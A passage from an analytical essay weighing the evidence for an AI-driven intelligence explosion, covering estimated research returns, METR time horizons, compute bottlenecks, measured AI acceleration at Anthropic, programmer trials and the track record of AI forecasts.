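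The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

The result depends heavily on the choice of source. The price data alone would give 1.36, and the 9% figure alone about 0.1. Without the 9% figure, and with the other weights kept in proportion, Tadepalli's result would have been 1.26. His denominator counts only people, although experiments also used a rapidly growing amount of compute. Counting that compute, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower his central value to 0.8.

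### Capability returns and METR's time horizons

Nobody outside the laboratories can observe the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli infers the share from time horizons.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the time-horizon method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, giving them the same instructions as the AI agents and usually no AI help. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

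The version of its test suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. From 2023 it doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), which is about sevenfold growth a year. Time horizons for 80% success are shorter but have doubled at the same rate.

These tasks are tidier than real work. They have a clear goal, are scored automatically and need little outside context. Of the 16 features METR lists as making work messy, the average task has 3.2 and none has more than 8. Long tasks are also scarce. METR puts 31 at eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of these, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

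To convert a time horizon into the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli assumes that research work is spread across task lengths in the same way as the 96 longer tasks that people have completed. For T above four hours, the share of working time in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon therefore lets AI do 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people could do before. If only people can do 40% of the work at first, one doubling reduces that share to 16% and another reduces it to about 6%.

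The exponent comes from only the 15 of 96 tasks that take longer than four hours. If Tadepalli instead fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent drops to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of what is left. METR also chose its tasks to test models rather than to represent a researcher's week.

Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which a software explosion can't count on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. In continuous rates, time horizons grew by 1.93 a year, so the capability returns are

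(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. By this estimate, AI is learning new research tasks much faster than an explosion requires.

### What the simulations found

All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli had a computer draw them at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
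| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. He considers this result more robust than the 49% because it doesn't depend on whether either number is above 1. Capability returns in the typical draw were only 2.01, well below the central estimate, because some of his ranges extend much further in the unfavourable direction.

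The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would have produced a different share. The figure also assumes that the model is right. In the model, AI never takes over research completely and gains no special advantage from developing better research taste than the best humans, which some forecasters expect to drive an explosion. Including either effect might raise the figure, but including the compute that experiments need would probably lower it.

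The data are also old for this field. The price estimates end in November 2025 and METR's trend ends in January 2026, so neither covers the systems that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems that autumn.

### Whether compute stops the loop

Many people who doubt that software alone could produce an explosion think a shortage of chips for running experiments would prevent one. AIs doing the research might use chips more efficiently than people do, but once they had eliminated the waste, each advance would take more experiments as ideas got harder to find.

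Economists describe this with a formula for combining two inputs. Let C be compute and N research labour, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of progress is

(½C^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements. With compute fixed, speed then has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour the laboratory adds. A few values show how much depends on ρ:

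| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | None |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI has pointed out that ρ is about −0.4 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If ρ is similar in AI research, a software explosion would end early.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure how readily compute and staff can replace each other in AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards compute. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if compute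 and staff can readily replace each other, and 0 if adding one is no use without adding the other.

They got 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute easily. But ideas for large models may need testing on large models, so they repeated the calculation on the assumption that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the biggest training runs. This gave −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make compute and labour near-perfect complements.

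If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only r > 1. If it is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find, and then a fixed team of people could set one off without any AI. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts their estimates of 1.89, 1.26 and 0.96 to 0.63, 0.42 and 0.32, all below the threshold.

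The data are not enough to tell which of these cases holds. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The assumption also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, though the two sources may divide up the spending differently. The optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

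Tom Davidson argues against a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates from manufacturing come from periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, and he thinks it is reckless to apply them to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

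His more interesting point is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute that a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the ordinary condition, r > 1, applies again. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that their number doesn't grow if the largest models use up the saved compute.

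Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments haven't been the main constraint so far. But that may be because skilled researchers were scarcer. If AI made research labour abundant, experiments could become the main constraint.

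Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, given that researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and improve every part of the process. If he is right, compute would do little to restrain an explosion early on but might well stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion that increases effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. This is an informed guess, because nobody has measured ρ well.

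Even at ρ = −0.2, a laboratory with a thousand times the research labour would start out at ten times its present speed. A compute bottleneck that prevented lasting acceleration could therefore still allow a large initial jump in speed.

### Training time, chips and energy

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the time needed to train each new AI model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the theoretical maximum rate of progress at about 100 times the recent rate, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day. That is hard to imagine when training runs last weeks or months, unless most of the gains come from scaffolding and other changes that don't need a new base model. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, if laboratories didn't use the savings to train larger models.

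Training time is a much smaller obstacle to the slow acceleration that Tadepalli's central estimate implies, with r near the threshold, than to the fast explosions that follow from r = 2 or 3. If r is 1.07 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the tenth still takes about eight months, so there is time for a training run in each.

Chips and energy limit the computing power available for AI research. A software explosion by definition needs no more of either, so a shortage of power stations can't rule it out directly. But a shortage would slow current progress. If 54% of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, then with no growth in compute, time horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131, even if software research continued at the same pace. AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. *What if Automating AI R&D Triggers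 an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) counts this as a second route to an explosion, though it concentrates on software as the more pressing concern. The hardware route is probably slower because it depends on factories and construction, but it would relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop the software loop.

### What an estimate near the threshold is worth

These estimates don't establish that an explosion will happen. With r at 1.07, lowering efficiency returns by 6 or 7% would reverse the conclusion, and the sources' estimates differ by far more than that. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as meaning that the chances are about even.

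Although the estimates of r around 1 are uncertain, they narrow the range of plausible values. The published work makes values as extreme as a hundredth or a hundred hard to defend, and nearly all the central values lie between 0.8 and 2. The conditions would be hopelessly out of reach only if these values were all too high by a large factor. Compute bottlenecks could cause such an error, since they might cut every estimate to a third. But that objection concerns a quantity that people can measure, unlike the objection that an explosion is merely conceivable.

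Fermi was in a stronger position in September 1941. His k of 0.87 was below the threshold, but he had measured it directly and knew how to raise it. Researchers have only indirect measures of r, some from the wrong kind of software, and don't know whether r will rise or fall as AI takes over more of the work. So an intelligence explosion partly passes the test of measured conditions. *What if Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion "is possible". That wording is fair if it means that the best available numbers are compatible with an explosion, but it would be too weak if the numbers reliably favoured one.

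The rate of efficiency progress matters most of Tadepalli's six inputs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The growth of time horizons gets much more public attention but accounts for almost none of the uncertainty, because capability usually passes its threshold anyway. AI companies could help reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute each successive model needs to reach the same scores.

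That ranking covers only what is in the model, however. Even if we knew precisely how much efficiency had improved, we wouldn't know how much of that progress would have happened without more chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing how much each team improves the software. If teams with little compute did nearly as well as the others, and their improvements still worked on large models, the case for a bottleneck would be much weaker. Only a few companies could check whether the improvements work at the largest scale, because checking an idea there takes as much compute as training a leading model.

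## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The last of the four tests for a live possibility is whether people have observed its early stages. In 1939 Szilard and Fermi counted slightly more neutrons coming out of uranium than had gone in. The equivalent for an intelligence explosion would be AI measurably speeding up AI development. The most relevant evidence is an outside estimate of how fast one company, Anthropic, is improving its models. Randomised trials with programmers have a more reliable design, but they tested older models on ordinary software. Anthropic's figures about its own staff and models are newer and more detailed than the trials, but easier to doubt. Counts of how much code AI writes are the weakest evidence.

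### Anthropic's pace of progress

The outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

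METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Like a chess rating, the index has no natural unit, so another scale could give a different ratio.

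The result also depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The best models also now complete most of the tasks in many benchmarks, so these benchmarks can show little further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's own tests of public models are also becoming less able to measure progress.

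Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the company's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He grants that this was a valid reading based on released models alone. Few people outside Anthropic had seen the unreleased models' scores before.

Factors other than AI could also explain a faster pace. METR ruled out one of them with confidence, faster growth in the training compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

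Better methods are one such factor. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People can invent a method like that without help from AI, and it then speeds up progress for a while without a feedback loop.

The public can check the 1.9 figure much better than the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the missing evidence includes detailed estimates of AI's own contribution, data on better algorithms, intermediate training results and projections for future models. METR regrets that readers have to rely so heavily on its judgement.

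That judgement is reasonably independent. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. But METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and Anthropic turned down some of its requests for data. Chan and Huamani add that team members disagreed with each other on some points. The 80% figure is an informed opinion based on evidence that others can't see, so it deserves more weight than a company's own claim but less than a published measurement.

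### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's two numbers into one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the acceleration due to AI alone at 1.7 times. One gets this figure by treating the causes as factors that multiply. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, its factor is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and everything else supplies 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The two factors multiply to 2. If one instead credits AI with 80% of the extra speed, the answer is 1.8, so the method of division hardly matters here. The inputs matter much more.

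Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that goes into training models, but laboratories also use a great deal of compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and some of the acceleration then comes from the chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

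labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of that doubling. Multiplying this by METR's 80% would put AI's share at 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half, and says this doesn't depend on the formula used here.

An explanation of why Anthropic is moving faster can fairly credit AI with the effect of the extra chips, because AI made them worth buying. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the amount of hardware is fixed, so only the contribution of labour counts. The table shows how much faster AI alone would make progress under each assumption, for METR's central estimate and for the two values that would not have surprised METR.

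| Total acceleration | AI's part, at a share of 80% | AI's part, at a share of 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.12 times |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 1.36 times |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 1.62 times |

Every entry is above 1, but the top right one is small enough that people could easily mistake it for ordinary variation between models.

Speeding up the whole process modestly requires speeding up the researchers much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps to calculate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

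Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and only software progress has sped up. If each used to contribute half, software's contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for overall progress to double its pace while compute grows at its old rate. If software used to contribute two thirds, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

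Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's figure depends on assuming that AI caused nearly all the acceleration and that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough to explain the acceleration.

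### Trials with programmers

METR has also measured the effect of AI on individual people in randomized trials. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had done so by 20%. The slowdown applies to the models of that time and to people who knew their code very well. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured remains more relevant, since much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

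In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The second trial probably understates the benefit. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR's explanation, reposted by Conffab as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, adds that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who joined. Some participants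 ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long they spent on each task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. Even with values chosen to favour AI, the corrected speed-up is about 20%. METR considers its data an unreliable guide to the current effect and is changing the study's design.

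A 20% speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one Cotra infers, but the two figures come from different situations. The second trial covered open-source maintainers using models from late 2025. Anthropic's researchers use newer models, some of them unreleased, with far more computing power. They can also rearrange their work around whatever AI does well, whereas participants in the trial got tasks one at a time. These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. A trial inside an AI company that randomly assigned work to people with and without the latest models would give better evidence than another survey.

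### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published its most detailed figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that they are all self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Investors pay more for a company whose product seems to be improving itself.

Anthropic also has a reason to report a lower number. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97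 from one of the indicators in that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The best-known figures are for code at Anthropic. Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. Code output is also rising elsewhere. GitHub, where most programmers store their code, recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, though few people would say that the world's software improved 14 times as fast.

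Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judges what counts as success. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found the cause in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days. Such work is a large part of AI research, and delays in it hold up everything else.

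In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial suggests why. Programmers in that trial believed AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. Their error may have been different, but the trial shows how large such errors can be. METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer choices. In that survey, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

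People may also mean different things by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning: the company would do equally well if it lost all its AI but every employee did everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, considered an effect that large very unlikely. Someone who produces four times as many programs and charts, many of which they wouldn't have bothered with before, may honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this standard. Still, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate.

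Anthropic also runs fixed tests, which don't depend on anyone's impressions. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

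On this test, which had a fixed goal and an exact measure of success, models went from about the level of a skilled person to far beyond it in less than a year. The 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its own models that much faster, because the test's starting code left a lot of room for improvement, while engineers had already worked hard on the code the company uses.

In another experiment, AI agents did a piece of research from beginning to end, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as when people train it on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of computing.

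The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other, which is closer to research than rewriting code is. But they put in perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents could try one idea after another, using the score to see whether they were making progress. When Anthropic tried the result on models of the size it sells, it did not carry over cleanly. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and an intelligence explosion needs improvements that still work on large models.

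Comparable figures from other laboratories are hard to find. METR's figure of 1.4, which covers models from all developers, suggests that either the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic or Anthropic's index overrates its recent models. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. It also suggested watching chip rental prices, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly. Outsiders can observe these prices without any company's permission, but a boom in customer demand would also raise them.

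### Research taste

Most of this evidence concerns work with a clear goal. Anthropic says that people are still much better than AI at research taste, which means judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. If Floridi is right that AI acts without understanding, we would expect this weakness to last.

As long as only people can choose research directions, their work limits how fast research can go, however good AI becomes at the rest. Anthropic replies that progress in AI depends mostly on many small improvements and rarely on a brilliant idea, and that people who spend all their time choosing directions can guide much more work than before. Both points are fair and support a large speed-up, but not an unlimited one.

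Anthropic tested this judgement on 129 moments from its researchers' own sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. In each session, the researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models the work up to the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

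This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Given the success rates in the two tests, a model would beat the researcher in more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of the researcher's moves were detours.

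The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably real, although with 129 cases each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. The judge is also a Claude model, and it may give higher ratings to suggestions similar to its own.

Anthropic's test also covers only part of research taste. The model starts from a half-finished investigation whose results point towards the next step. Someone choosing a research programme has to predict which idea will prove worthwhile before anyone has tried it. AI could therefore gain the everyday judgement needed to keep an experiment on course but remain poor at choosing a research programme. Developers can train a model to pick the next step because they soon find out whether it helped. They may wait years to find out whether a research programme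 was worthwhile, so they have much less data to train on.

### A faster process or a self-sustaining one

Sceptics can accept all of this and still say that the key evidence is missing, because no AI system has yet kept improving itself for long, without people, on problems of its own choosing. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Zhang and colleagues found in July that when models rewrite their own answers, the gains usually stop after a few rounds. Even several good rounds in a laboratory might not compound, because a large gain in one generation need not make the next one come sooner.

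This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun, but a weaker answer to the claim that one is plausible. A process can be plausible, and not just logically possible, well before it sustains itself. On 1 December 1942, nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, but Fermi was right to expect one the next day.

The nuclear pile also shows why a doubled pace is ambiguous. If k is 0.5, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or 2 neutrons in all. The pile doubles the count but is far below the threshold, so the reaction dies out when the physicist removes the source. In AI research, people are still the source. A laboratory that moves twice as fast with AI could be close to the threshold or far below it.

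*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic has itself described a bottleneck in code review, where human reviewers could not keep up once Claude was writing most of the code. Claude now reads every change first, and the company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic also has far more ideas for new projects than it can pursue. These bottlenecks look removable, but people could start working on each one only after it became visible.

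The most direct way to distinguish a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining one could be to measure the pace of progress over several more generations of models, with compute for experiments either held constant or subtracted. After a one-off speed-up, progress would settle at about the new rate and later slow down as the easy ideas ran out, whereas in a self-sustaining process the rate would keep rising. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because by Cotra's reasoning AI's help has to keep growing to maintain it. METR's present interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also so wide that a rise from 2 to 2.5 might not stand out for some time.

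A laboratory could find out sooner by giving some teams last year's model and others the newest one, with the same number of chips, and comparing how much each team improves the software. If each new model speeds up the work more than the growing difficulty slows it down, the loop is above the threshold. If the newest model helps barely more than its predecessor, the speed-up is levelling off, even if it is already large.

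The laboratory could also let agents choose the problems as well as solve them, over several rounds without human correction, and then test whether the resulting models are better at research than the ones that started. If the models kept improving, the process would be sustaining itself, as Fermi's pile did. Progress that stopped after two or three rounds would suggest that human judgement was still essential. The experiment could be dangerous if it succeeded, so a careful laboratory would run it first with small models, though the results might not carry over to larger ones.

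Some of the necessary data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. AI's share of the research would show whether people are still the source of improvements, and the division of compute would help to test Tadepalli's explanation. To show whether each improvement leads to a larger one, companies would also have to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, which Anthropic asked METR to leave out.

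## Forecasts and expert opinion as evidence

Anthropic withheld much of what METR saw, so outsiders have to judge the prospect of an intelligence explosion partly by what experts believe. But expert belief doesn't change what is feasible. Atomic energy was feasible even though Rutherford dismissed it, and none of the four tests for a live possibility depends on anyone's opinion.

Expert belief can still be evidence that a possibility passes those tests, as long as the experts would have believed something else if the facts had been different. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that if nobody at the AI companies thought AI could take over their coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't. Since some of them do expect it, their expectation must count for something. That expectation counts for less if they would have held it whatever the facts were,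 and for little if outsiders can examine the same facts themselves.

Floridi argues that forecasts of this kind deserve distrust because they have failed for decades and many of the people who make them have money at stake.

### Failed predictions on both sides

The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists many of the failures. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. The website also includes Good's twentieth-century forecast.

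A collection of failures can't show how often forecasters fail, because it leaves out the forecasts that succeeded. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. The list is a good reason to distrust early dates, but a weaker reason to think the predicted machines will never exist. Moravec later moved his date to 2040, and around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Their forecasts are still open, and they look much better now than they did ten years ago.

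Forecasts of slow progress have also been wrong. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey in which the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who had predicted such progress, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But Schmidt had been wrong in 2013, in the remark about the Turing test that prompted Floridi's bet.

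In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were earning $100 billion a year by July.

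In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from a best measured figure of about five. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

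Forecasters sometimes overestimated progress too. They expected AI to solve 88% of the programming tasks in a test called SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it solved 81%. Most of them correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So the recent underestimates were mainly of test scores and company revenue. Someone who predicts next year's scores well may still predict ultraintelligence poorly, and every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed has been wrong.

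Researchers' longer-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They gave the same chance that all human occupations would be automated by 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the matter through, and that expertise in building AI does not guarantee skill at predicting its progress.

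### People with something to sell

One way to test Floridi's second reason is to compare forecasters who have a financial stake with those who don't. Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This suggests multiplying their timelines by up to three rather than ignoring them. But anyone who always says "soon" will seem accurate when progress is fast, and 18 months is a short period for judging forecasts.

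Companies can also be penalized for exaggerating in some statements to investors. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That could attract buyers, but American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the warning deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

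### What 25 researchers thought in 2025

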